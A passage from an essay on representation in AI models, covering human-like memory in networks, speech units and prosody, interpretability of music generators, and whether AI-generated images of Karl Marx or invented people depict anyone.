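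The difference could come from the input or from what the networks learned to do with it. To separate these, Bai and colleagues froze the recurrent weights, which update a network's memory at each step. They then gave the network the other kind of input and retrained only the layers that connect the memory to the input and the answer. The table shows the resulting correlations with people.

| Recurrent weights | Photographs as input | Codes as input |
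|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | 0.452 | 0.138 |
| Trained on codes | 0.446 | 0.082 |
| Random, never trained | 0.274 | 0.126 |

When the input was photographs, weights trained on codes produced results almost as similar to people's as weights trained on photographs did. No weights produced results nearly as similar when the input was codes, so the likeness to people depended mainly on the input. The identity codes make any two different cars equally distinct, but an image encoder gives similar-looking cars similar vectors, so a network that uses those vectors will tend to confuse the cars, as people do.

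This result favours formats that preserve degrees of similarity, but it doesn't show that the networks used pictures. Each photograph reached the memory as a single vector with no grid of parts, which fits Gärdenfors's geometric view at least as well as Kosslyn's pictorial one. The encoders had also learned from large collections of images before the experiment, so the benefit may come from that training rather than from the photographs themselves. Training on words doesn't seem to be essential, since DINOv3, which learned without captions, gave the most human-like results.

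Large models can also be accurate without responding as people do. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than people on these memory tasks, but large vision-language models like it generally matched the human pattern of responses less well than the small networks trained on photographs. Likewise, we can't tell from the scores in *Artificial Phantasia* whether GPT-5 finds the umbrella the way a person does. A closer comparison would check whether people and models fail on the same letter puzzles, and whether rotating a letter further makes mistakes more likely for people, models or both.

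## Sound and music, where there may be nothing to denote

Sounds vary more than photographs in what, if anything, they are about. Many spoken words denote things. A dog's bark has a source, but nobody is using it as a symbol. A string quartet usually has no subject. A theory based on denotation therefore applies most to speech and least to instrumental music.

### Speech units and phonemes

A network that learns from speech without transcripts has no list of sounds to start from, and nothing in the waveform marks where one sound ends and the next begins. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that sorts short slices of sound into k groups. The algorithm assigns each slice to the nearest of k central points, moves each point to the average of its slices, and repeats. Each group's number serves as the label for its slices, and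 the network learns to predict the labels of hidden stretches from the sound around them.

*Speech Pre-training with Acoustic Piece* (2022) describes two rounds of training for the base model. The first uses 100 groups based on simple acoustic measurements, and the second uses 500 groups based on vectors from the sixth layer of the network produced by the first. Hsu and colleagues report that the consistency of the labels matters more than their quality.

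The resulting units match phonemes fairly well. Labrak (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, measured how often each unit coincided with each phoneme and found that units specialise in particular phonemes, with some confusion between similar-sounding ones. But a phoneme usually corresponds to several units. One track of the benchmark *DiscoPhon* (2026) allows 256 units and treats them roughly as allophones, the variants of a phoneme. For example, the "p" in "pin" has a puff of air that the "p" in "spin" lacks. A harder track requires one unit per phoneme, although linguists find it difficult to say how many phonemes a language has.

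The vectors behind the units also have structure. *[b] = [d]* (2026) reports that in speech models, the vector arithmetic [d] − [t] + [p] gives [b]. The vocal cords vibrate for [d] but not for [t], and the same difference separates [b] from [p], so the vectors seem to have a direction for voicing.

None of this involves denotation. The sounds [b] and [p] help to distinguish "bear" from "pear" but don't stand for anything themselves. Even in speech, a theory based on denotation applies only once the units form words or meaningful parts of words.

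### What a transcript leaves out

"She didn't take the money" suggests that somebody else took it if the speaker stresses "she", and that she took something else if the speaker stresses "money". A plain transcript omits this stress, along with the speaker's timing, mood and voice.

In *Philosophy in a New Key* (1942), the American philosopher Susanne Langer argued that vocabulary and syntax alone determine what a statement means, and that inflection at most affects the listener's reaction. The example of the money counts against this, as does another passage in the same book, where she lists "emphatic voice-inflections" among the ways speakers tie general words to particular things.

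In some languages, pitch distinguishes words. In Mandarin, "ma" means "mother" with a high, level pitch and "horse" with a dipping one. *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) studied Mandarin and Yorùbá and found that discrete speech units capture such tones poorly. Units that match consonants and vowels well can therefore miss differences between words.

Models that pass continuous vectors from an audio encoder to a language model can preserve more information, but they don't necessarily use it. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traced prosody, emotion and voice quality through several audio-language models and found that all the encoders represented them strongly, but the models often failed to use them later. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about prosody by intervening on the internal states of four models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3.

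*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes TextPro-SLM, a system that gives a language model an embedding for prosody. Trained on about 1,000 hours of audio, it outperformed the systems it was compared with on four tests of understanding what speech conveys beyond its words. Without training on such tasks, its performance dropped substantially, even though the language model still received the embedding. Supplying more prosody embeddings helped only modestly. Teaching the model to use prosody seems to be harder than supplying it.

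### Sounds with a source

In Peirce's terms, a recording of a bark is an index, because a dog caused it. The recording doesn't denote the dog, but a network's internal state can still have the function of signalling that a dog is barking.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, looked for such states in HuBERT and in Whisper, a speech recogniser. They used sparse autoencoders and found features for environmental noises, laughter and whispering. They had to remove 19 to 27% of the features to erase one of these concepts. They consider that a small share, but it means that no single feature stands for laughter the way a word does.

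Whisper sometimes detects speech where there is none. Aparin and colleagues reduced these false detections by 70% by adjusting the model's features, with little effect on the accuracy of its transcripts. As with the apple unit, a state can be wrong without naming anything. It is less clear what such states signal. Training only on recordings does not require a network to distinguish a dog from a loudspeaker playing a bark, so its state may represent the sound and not the animal.

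### Langer and Goodman on music

The hardest case is instrumental music with no words, story or other non-musical element, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Music* calls "pure" music. Mournful lyrics help to explain why a song expresses sadness, but the sadness of a string quartet has to be explained without them.

Langer's answer starts by distinguishing *discursive* symbolism, such as language, from *presentational* symbolism, such as pictures and music. Words have fairly stable meanings, combine into larger units, and can be defined by other words. The parts of a picture or a piece of music have meaning only through their relations within the whole, so no dictionary could translate them. This distinction differs from the one between discrete and continuous. Codec tokens, for example, come from a finite list, as words do, but each token's effect depends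 on its neighbours, which makes them more like the parts of a presentational symbol.

Langer called music an "unconsummated symbol" because it has the form of a symbol but, apart from a few imitations such as cuckoo calls, doesn't stand for anything fixed. Langer thought that music reflects how feelings rise, fall and intertwine, and that the same piece can suit both a sad and a happy interpretation because the two feelings may develop in similar ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susanne Langer* (2026) reports the objection that Langer never explained what structure an emotion has. Without that explanation, it is hard to test whether a piece of music shares an emotion's structure.

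Goodman held that music can refer to things without denoting them. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Guerreiro's *Framing Resemblances* (2024), that music may "exemplify rhythmic patterns" and "express peace or pomp or passion". A march can exemplify its beat, which it literally has, and express pomp, which it has only metaphorically.

Critics doubt that the reference adds anything. Monroe Beardsley held that artworks simply exhibit their important properties. James O. Young suggests that even Goodman may not have clearly understood the theory, and argues that it either reduces to the view that sad music resembles sad people or makes no sense. Guerreiro replies with Mozart's *A Musical Joke* (K. 522), which is full of deliberate blunders and clichés. If the piece had these faults without referring to them, it would be bad music, not a parody of bad music. This reply works well for parody but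 less well for an ordinary sad melody, which could sound sad without drawing attention to its sadness.

### Scores, waveforms and tokens

A score comes close to meeting Goodman's conditions for a notation. A quarter note is written as one symbol and lasts half a second at 120 beats a minute. The music generator MusicGen works with sound at 32,000 samples a second, so half a second of sound takes 16,000 samples. MusicGen's codec turns these into tokens over 25 time steps of 20 milliseconds each.

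The score also differs in that it specifies a class of performances, while a waveform or a sequence of tokens specifies one particular sound. Two violinists can play the same written note with different tone and timing, and both performances comply with the score, but their waveforms differ and their tokens usually do too.

In one respect the score is more detailed than the sound. It distinguishes the step from C to E flat, a minor third, from the step from C to D sharp, an augmented second, although a pianist plays the same two keys for both. Strictly, this breaks Goodman's fourth condition, since one sound complies with two characters. Guerreiro points out that the two intervals are acoustically identical in isolation but can sound different in context. A network that receives only audio would have to infer the difference from the surrounding harmony.

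### Probing for music theory

Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, tested whether two music generators, MusicGen and the older Jukebox, recover anything like the categories of a score. They created SynTheory, a collection of short artificial clips that each isolate one concept. For example, the chord clips cover four types of chord on 92 instruments. They averaged each model's activations over four seconds and trained probes to identify the concept.

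The table shows the share of correct answers, except for tempo, where the score measures how much of the variation the probe predicted.

| Source of the vectors | Tempo | Chord types | Scales | Intervals | Chord progressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 0.971 |
| MusicGen, small version | 0.969 | 0.990 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| MusicGen's codec alone | 0.947 | 0.879 | 0.383 | 0.965 | 0.330 |
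| Handcrafted audio features | 0.947 | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.868 |

The handcrafted features in the last row did about as well as MusicGen on most concepts. These features are measurements that engineers compute directly from the sound, such as the energy at each of the twelve pitch classes. This makes the results less impressive, because a probe can find chords and scales even if the generator hasn't developed any special representation of them.

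The progressions are more informative because six of the 19 contain the same four chords in different orders. A codec vector mostly describes a brief moment, so averaging these vectors loses most of the order, which probably explains the codec's low score. MusicGen's later vectors can also contain information about earlier chords, which averaging preserves.

*Harmonic Circuit* (2026) goes beyond probing by tracing chord progression to a sparse flow of information inside models that work with written notes instead of audio. It limits this claim to the Western tonal music it tested.

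### Rings of chords and features without names

A chord keeps its character when a musician moves every note up by the same amount. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, used this to find structure in two music models, MuQ and MusicFM. They made three versions of each recording, each a semitone (the smallest step on a piano) higher than the one before, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each version. They required the three autoencoders to use the same numbered features at the same moments, so if feature 40 responds to C major in the first autoencoder, feature 40 in the second should respond to C sharp major. They then looked in the first autoencoder for the feature most like the second autoencoder's feature 40, and called it the successor of the first autoencoder's feature 40.

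In both models, following each feature to its successor produced two rings of twelve features, one for major chords and one for minor. Finding the rings required no labels, and a few labelled examples were then enough to name every feature in a ring. In one collection of pop songs, MuQ's rings identified the root of the chord about 80% of the time, compared with 84% for a specialised system. The method favours rings of twelve because its steps are twelfths of an octave. It also establishes only the features' order, and they need not lie on a circle in the model's space.

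MuQ had another ring that Lin and Xia had not seen reported before. In a piece in B flat major, one of the ring's features was active when the chord's root was E flat, the fourth note of the scale. In another key, a different feature marked the fourth note. This resembles a grammatical role because it depends on a chord's place in the key, but it doesn't denote anything.

Probes also detected the first and fifth notes of the scale, but the autoencoders found no clear features for them. Lin and Xia suggest that the probes inferred the key from chord information, and showed that simple rules could do this. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a model has a separate state for the concept. The model could still have one that the autoencoders missed, because they can find only features that suit their method.

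Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, searched MusicGen without deciding in advance what to look for. After removing features that were active in too many or too few clips, they had 4,697. Some matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others had no established musical term:

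- electronic beeps and glitches
- a single instrument holding a single note
- bell-like sounds that waver
- romantic, pop-style piano with the rigid timing of computer playback

Singh and colleagues could still describe these features in a few words, but they show that a model's groupings needn't follow the vocabulary of music theory. Probes for known concepts would probably have missed these features.

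The researchers then tested whether features affected the music by adding them to the model's activations while it generated a "simple melody". This moved the music towards the feature's own examples for 15 to 35% of features, depending on the autoencoder. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose which version best matched an example of the feature. They picked the steered version 66 times out of 100, the original 17 times, and a version altered in a random direction 17 times. The sets came from the 50 features that were easiest to steer, so the result shows only that some features influence the music.

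Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, linked features of audio codecs to pitch, loudness and timbre, and tracked these properties as a generator produced a piece. They divided each property into discrete steps beforehand, so their results don't show whether the codecs represent these properties in steps or continuously.

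### Could a model's state exemplify a musical property?

If music refers by exemplification, perhaps the states of a music model do too. But a thing can exemplify only properties it has, which rules out most cases, since the vector for a loud passage is not itself loud. Rhythm is a possible exception. At 120 beats a minute, a beat comes every 25 steps in MusicGen, and a feature that became active every 25 steps would literally have the same regular pattern as the music.

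It would still need to refer to that pattern, and philosophers disagree about what this kind of reference is. *Five Ways of (not) Defining Exemplification* treats exemplification as a basic notion of Goodman's theory that cannot be defined in terms of other notions. That may be right, but it gives an experimenter nothing to look for inside a network.

van der Berg (2012), in *Towards defending a semantic theory of expression in art*, adopts Mark Textor's proposal that exemplification depends on recognising an intention. A customer understands that the tailor is showing the swatch for its colour. Nothing comparable happens between the layers of a network, unless we treat one layer as a communicator and the next as its audience, and we have no good reason to do that.

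On Guerreiro's less demanding account, calling attention to a property is already a way of referring to it. A later layer might respond to a feature's regular pulse and ignore its strength, thereby selecting one property over the other. But then every property of a state that affects later processing would count as exemplified, and calling this "reference" would add nothing to the claim that the network uses the property.

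Teleosemantics explains more. On this theory, a state is about tempo if training gave it the function of tracking tempo. The state doesn't need to have a tempo itself, as a sample of tempo would.

Exemplification does describe what people did with the clips in these experiments. In the listening test, the example clip served as a sample, and the instruction to find the best match made it refer to a property. The instruction didn't specify which property, so listeners had to work that out. The researchers faced the same problem when they named each feature from the clips that activated it most. Clips of romantic computer-played piano share an instrument, a style and a rigid beat, and the feature could be responding to any of these.

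## What machine-generated pictures depict

Suppose a user types "Karl Marx reading in a library" into an image generator and gets what looks like an old photograph of a bearded man bent over a book. A woman who wasn't in the prompt sits behind him. Is this a picture of Marx, and is it a picture of any particular woman? Paintings depict people even though a paintbrush has no states that are about anything, so the generated picture could depict Marx whatever the generator's internal states represent.

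### The standard of correctness

Richard Wollheim held that people understand a picture by "seeing-in", which means seeing something in a flat surface, such as a man at a desk, while also being aware of the surface. Marchetti (2025), in *Triangulating Depiction*, describes this as a natural perceptual capacity that also lets people see faces in clouds and stains. Seeing-in is not enough for depiction, because a stain that looks like a face depicts nobody. Newall (2011), in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, adds the case of someone who can see a friend's face in a portrait by the Renaissance painter Pontormo, although the portrait depicts a Florentine nobleman.

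Wollheim therefore proposed a *standard of correctness*, which determines which of the things people can see in a picture it actually depicts. Someone who has watched many old films may see the actor Charles Laughton in Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII, but Holbein meant viewers to see the king. On this theory, a surface depicts something if and only if viewers can see that thing in it and its maker intends them to. *Depiction and Intention* notes that explaining meaning by what a speaker or maker intends is orthodox in the philosophy of language but highly controversial in the philosophy of art, where critics may object that it makes pictures too much like descriptions.

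Photographs seem to need a different rule. A snapshot can depict a passer-by the photographer never noticed, and a camera that goes off by accident still takes a picture of whatever is in front of it. Newall argues that a photograph depicts what was in front of the lens, because what it shows depends on what was there.

Newall derives both rules from the principle that a picture depicts only what its method of production can reliably convey about its subject. A painting reliably conveys what the painter meant to show and little else. Michelangelo seems to have based the Libyan Sibyl in the Sistine Chapel on drawings of a male model. Viewers can probably see the man's build in the fresco, but the fresco doesn't depict him.

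### Neither a painting nor a photograph

Marx was never photographed for the generated picture of him reading in a library. Gallo, in *The language of photography from certification of presence to certification of plausibility*, points out that generated images circulate as "photographs" and can serve as persuasive evidence, although they have no photographed referent. A real photograph of Marx reading would show a particular room on a particular day, but nothing determines the day on which the generated Marx is reading. Terrone, in *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, argues that a standard of correctness can determine the place and time of a scene, as well as which individuals and kinds of thing the picture shows and which visible features belong to them. A black-and-white photograph, for example, doesn't show its sitter as grey.

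The picture has no painter either, since the user chose the six words of the prompt but not the shape of the nose, the coat or the lamp. Unlike a painter, the user can get a likeness of Marx without knowing what he looked like.

In *Depiction and synthetic images* (*Philosophical Studies*), Masotti (2026) argues that generated images are strong counter-examples to the view that a picture depicts an object only if its maker intended the object to appear. Suppose a program picks names at random from an encyclopedia and sends them to an image generator. One picture looks exactly like Marx, though nobody had Marx in mind.

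A defender could argue that the developers intended the generator to depict whatever a prompt names. Robert Hopkins similarly proposed that the designers of cameras intend them to depict whatever they are pointed at. Newall replies that people everywhere understand photographs without knowing what the designers intended, and would understand accidental photographs in the same way if the designers had intended something else. This reply applies equally well to image generators.

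Masotti considers three responses and finds none satisfactory. The first is to explain depiction without intentions, but generated images are serious counter-examples to such theories too. The second is to give intention a different role, but Masotti doubts that any of several versions is plausible. The third is to accept that generated images depict nothing. This avoids the counter-examples but has counterintuitive consequences, including for ethics. For instance, if a fabricated picture of a politician taking a bribe didn't depict the politician, it would be harder to explain why the politician in particular has a complaint.

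*Deepfakes and depiction* defends the intention requirement for deepfakes, arguing that their creators have about as much control as people who draw or paint. The argument is plausible for someone who puts a chosen face into a chosen video, but less so for someone who types a short prompt and accepts the first result.

### Magnus on seeing Marx

Kendall Walton argued that people literally see Marx when they look at a photograph of him, but not when they look at a painting, because a painting depends on what the painter believed about Marx. The philosopher P. D. Magnus has asked whether people see Marx when they look at a generated image of him.

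In the blog post *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022), Magnus suggested that a photograph is *of* Marx, a painted portrait is *about* Marx, and a generated image merely resembles him. Magnus was not entirely happy with this answer, and it overlooks a causal connection. In *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (2023), Magnus points out that if Abraham Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, a generated Lincoln would probably have a different nose, because the generator learned from photographs of the real Lincoln. Likewise, if Marx had always been clean-shaven, a generated Marx would probably have no beard, whatever the user believed about him, and in this respect the generated image is like a photograph.

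Walton observed that verbal descriptions and sight lead to different mistakes. People who rely on a description may confuse a house with a horse or a hearse, because the words are similar, while people who rely on sight may confuse it with a barn. Both kinds of mistake can occur with generated images. In *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*, Magnus reports that the image generator Midjourney reliably produced Marx lookalikes for "Karl Marx", but for "Karl Marks" it produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a door knob and a scruffy man in glasses. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs.

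This conclusion concerns what people can see through a picture, and Magnus deliberately leaves depiction aside. But the spelling test also matters for depiction, because it shows that the picture is linked to Marx through his name. The name in the prompt has to match the name in the captions the generator learned from.

### Marx, an invented librarian and a stranger

Suppose the user now adds "with the librarian Ottilie Brandt", a character the user has made up. The new picture contains Marx, Ottilie and the unprompted woman in the background. Three things might determine whom each figure depicts:

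| What fixes reference | Marx | Ottilie | Woman in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's intention | Marx | The invented character | Nobody in particular |
| The causal link through training images and captions | Marx | Nobody, since no training image shows her | Nobody in particular, unless the generator has copied a photograph |
| The viewer's recognition | Marx, or someone who looks like him | Nobody, unless viewers already know the character | A woman, or whomever she happens to look like |

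For Marx, the three usually agree. They disagree if the user wants a picture of a neighbour who is also called Karl Marx. The result still shows the philosopher's face. By Wollheim's conditions, it depicts neither man, because viewers can't see the neighbour in it and the user didn't intend it to depict the philosopher. Most people would still say that it shows the philosopher, and the causal account explains why.

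The causal account has its own difficulty because it involves two causal chains. One runs from a person's face through photographs to the generator, and the other from the person's name through captions. Magnus jokes that a supposed photograph of Marx might really show a prize-winning Marx impersonator. If most of the training photographs captioned "Karl Marx" showed the impersonator, the first chain would lead back to the impersonator and the second to Marx. A causal theory needs a rule for deciding which of them the generated picture depicts. It can't rely on whom viewers recognize, since they would take the impersonator for Marx.

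It is also hard to find out which training pictures influenced a result. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to turn each picture into short structured statements, and compares the statements for generated and training images. This can reveal potential influences, but a match such as "man reads book" would link the library picture to a great many photographs, including some that made no difference to it. Stronger evidence would come from retraining the generator without particular photographs and checking whether the man's face changed.

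The causal account explains pictures of Ottilie less well, because neither chain leads back to a real person. Newall, following Dominic Lopes, explains pictures of fictional people by a collection of information that is true of them in make-believe. Honoré Daumier's illustrations depict Don Quixote because they draw on what Cervantes wrote. The user can create a similar collection by deciding that Ottilie is forty, stern and left-handed.

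An image generator will produce a picture from an invented name even if it doesn't recognize the name. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that unrelated prompts can produce closely similar "default images" when they contain terms Midjourney doesn't recognize. If the same happens with invented names, two novelists could get almost the same face for two different characters, and only the novelists' intentions would make the pictures depict different people.

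Choosing a generated picture to show Ottilie seems enough to make it depict her, even if the user's intention had little effect on the face, because nothing besides the user's decisions determines who she is. Newall imagines a society where photographers take pictures at random, file them by appearance, and later pull one out and title it. A photograph of a suitably shaped cloud could then become a picture of a horse. Newall considers this possible but says that no actual society treats photographs this way. Users of image generators now do something close to it, since Midjourney typically offers four images and the user picks one. A reader of Magnus's post argued that prompters supply the intention by choosing the image that suits their purpose, as a director does.

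The woman in the background is different again, because the user never thought of her and may not notice her. Terrone uses Renoir's painting of a dance at the Moulin de la Galette to show that viewers can understand a picture without knowing who everyone in it is. But a stranger in a real photograph is still a particular person, even if no one can identify her, whereas the generated woman is nobody in particular. In Goodman's terms, she makes the image a woman-picture without making it denote anyone, just as a picture of a unicorn is a unicorn-picture but denotes nothing.

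Newall's principle about reliable methods may offer a way to combine these verdicts, though Newall didn't apply it to image generators. A generator given a famous name reliably conveys roughly what that person looked like, so the picture can depict Marx and his beard. It doesn't reliably convey what coat he owned, and it conveys nothing about any individual woman in a library. For Ottilie, it can convey only what the user specifies or decides to accept. On this view, depiction depends on how well the generator has learned what the named person looks like, so the same kind of prompt might fail for a minor official with only a few captioned photographs.

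### Are the prompt and the picture interchangeable?

Names matter a great deal to these pictures, which may suggest that a generator simply translates words into another form. Wasielewski (2025), in *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?*, argues that text-to-image models are based on the premise that text and image are "interchangeable or exchangeable tokens". Wasielewski does not endorse this premise and contrasts it with the art theorist W. J. T. Mitchell's view that pictures and language are not "formally commensurable". The evidence for the premise is the vector space that captions and pictures share in CLIP.

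A prompt and the picture generated from it are not interchangeable. The picture adds details the prompt doesn't specify, and the same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture. Caldas Vianna's *Meaning and Language in Artificial Intelligence's own Linguistic Turn* notes that "lioness" yields "endless variations" of the animal. The picture can also leave out a meaning of the word, since a person can call a brave woman a lioness, but a generator will almost always draw the animal.

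Each picture is also far more specific than its prompt. At about 18 bits a word, "Karl Marx reading in a library" takes 108 bits, while a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million. These figures exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring pixels are often alike, but the picture must still include details that the prompt doesn't specify, such as which way Marx is facing.

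Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, studied how such details emerge in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal activations at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. The questions covered both details in the prompt and details it left out. For example, the prompt "capital letter a" didn't specify a colour, and the letter in the finished picture was dark green.

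Accuracy on prompted details stayed roughly the same from step to step, while accuracy on the others tended to rise. Layout and lighting were already fairly easy to read at step 6, but answers about textures, clothing and colours improved much more later. In the library picture, it might therefore be possible to read where the woman sits before reading the colour of her dress. (A wrong answer at step 6 doesn't prove that the generator hasn't settled a detail, since the language model may simply have failed to find it.)

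Some details that the user neither mentioned nor wanted come from associations between words. Wasielewski asked Midjourney for a school classroom with a hotel bed in it and got a bed with bright blue sheets and colourful pillows, like a child's. A request for trick-or-treaters in Christmas costumes produced what looked like a reindeer suit with orange fur, apparently because orange is a Halloween colour. Two pictures can't show how often this happens.

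Wasielewski calls the things in generated images "phantom objects" because they have no individual reference object. This is right about the hotel bed and the woman in the library, but Marx is different because the training pictures that gave the generated man his face mostly trace back to one person.

Translating a picture back into words also loses information. Someone who saw only the library picture could describe it as "an old man studying" or "a woman sitting behind a scholar", and could not confidently recover the original prompt. The default images are an extreme case, where unrelated prompts lead to almost the same picture. CLIP's shared space therefore makes it possible to compare words and pictures, but not to substitute one for the other.
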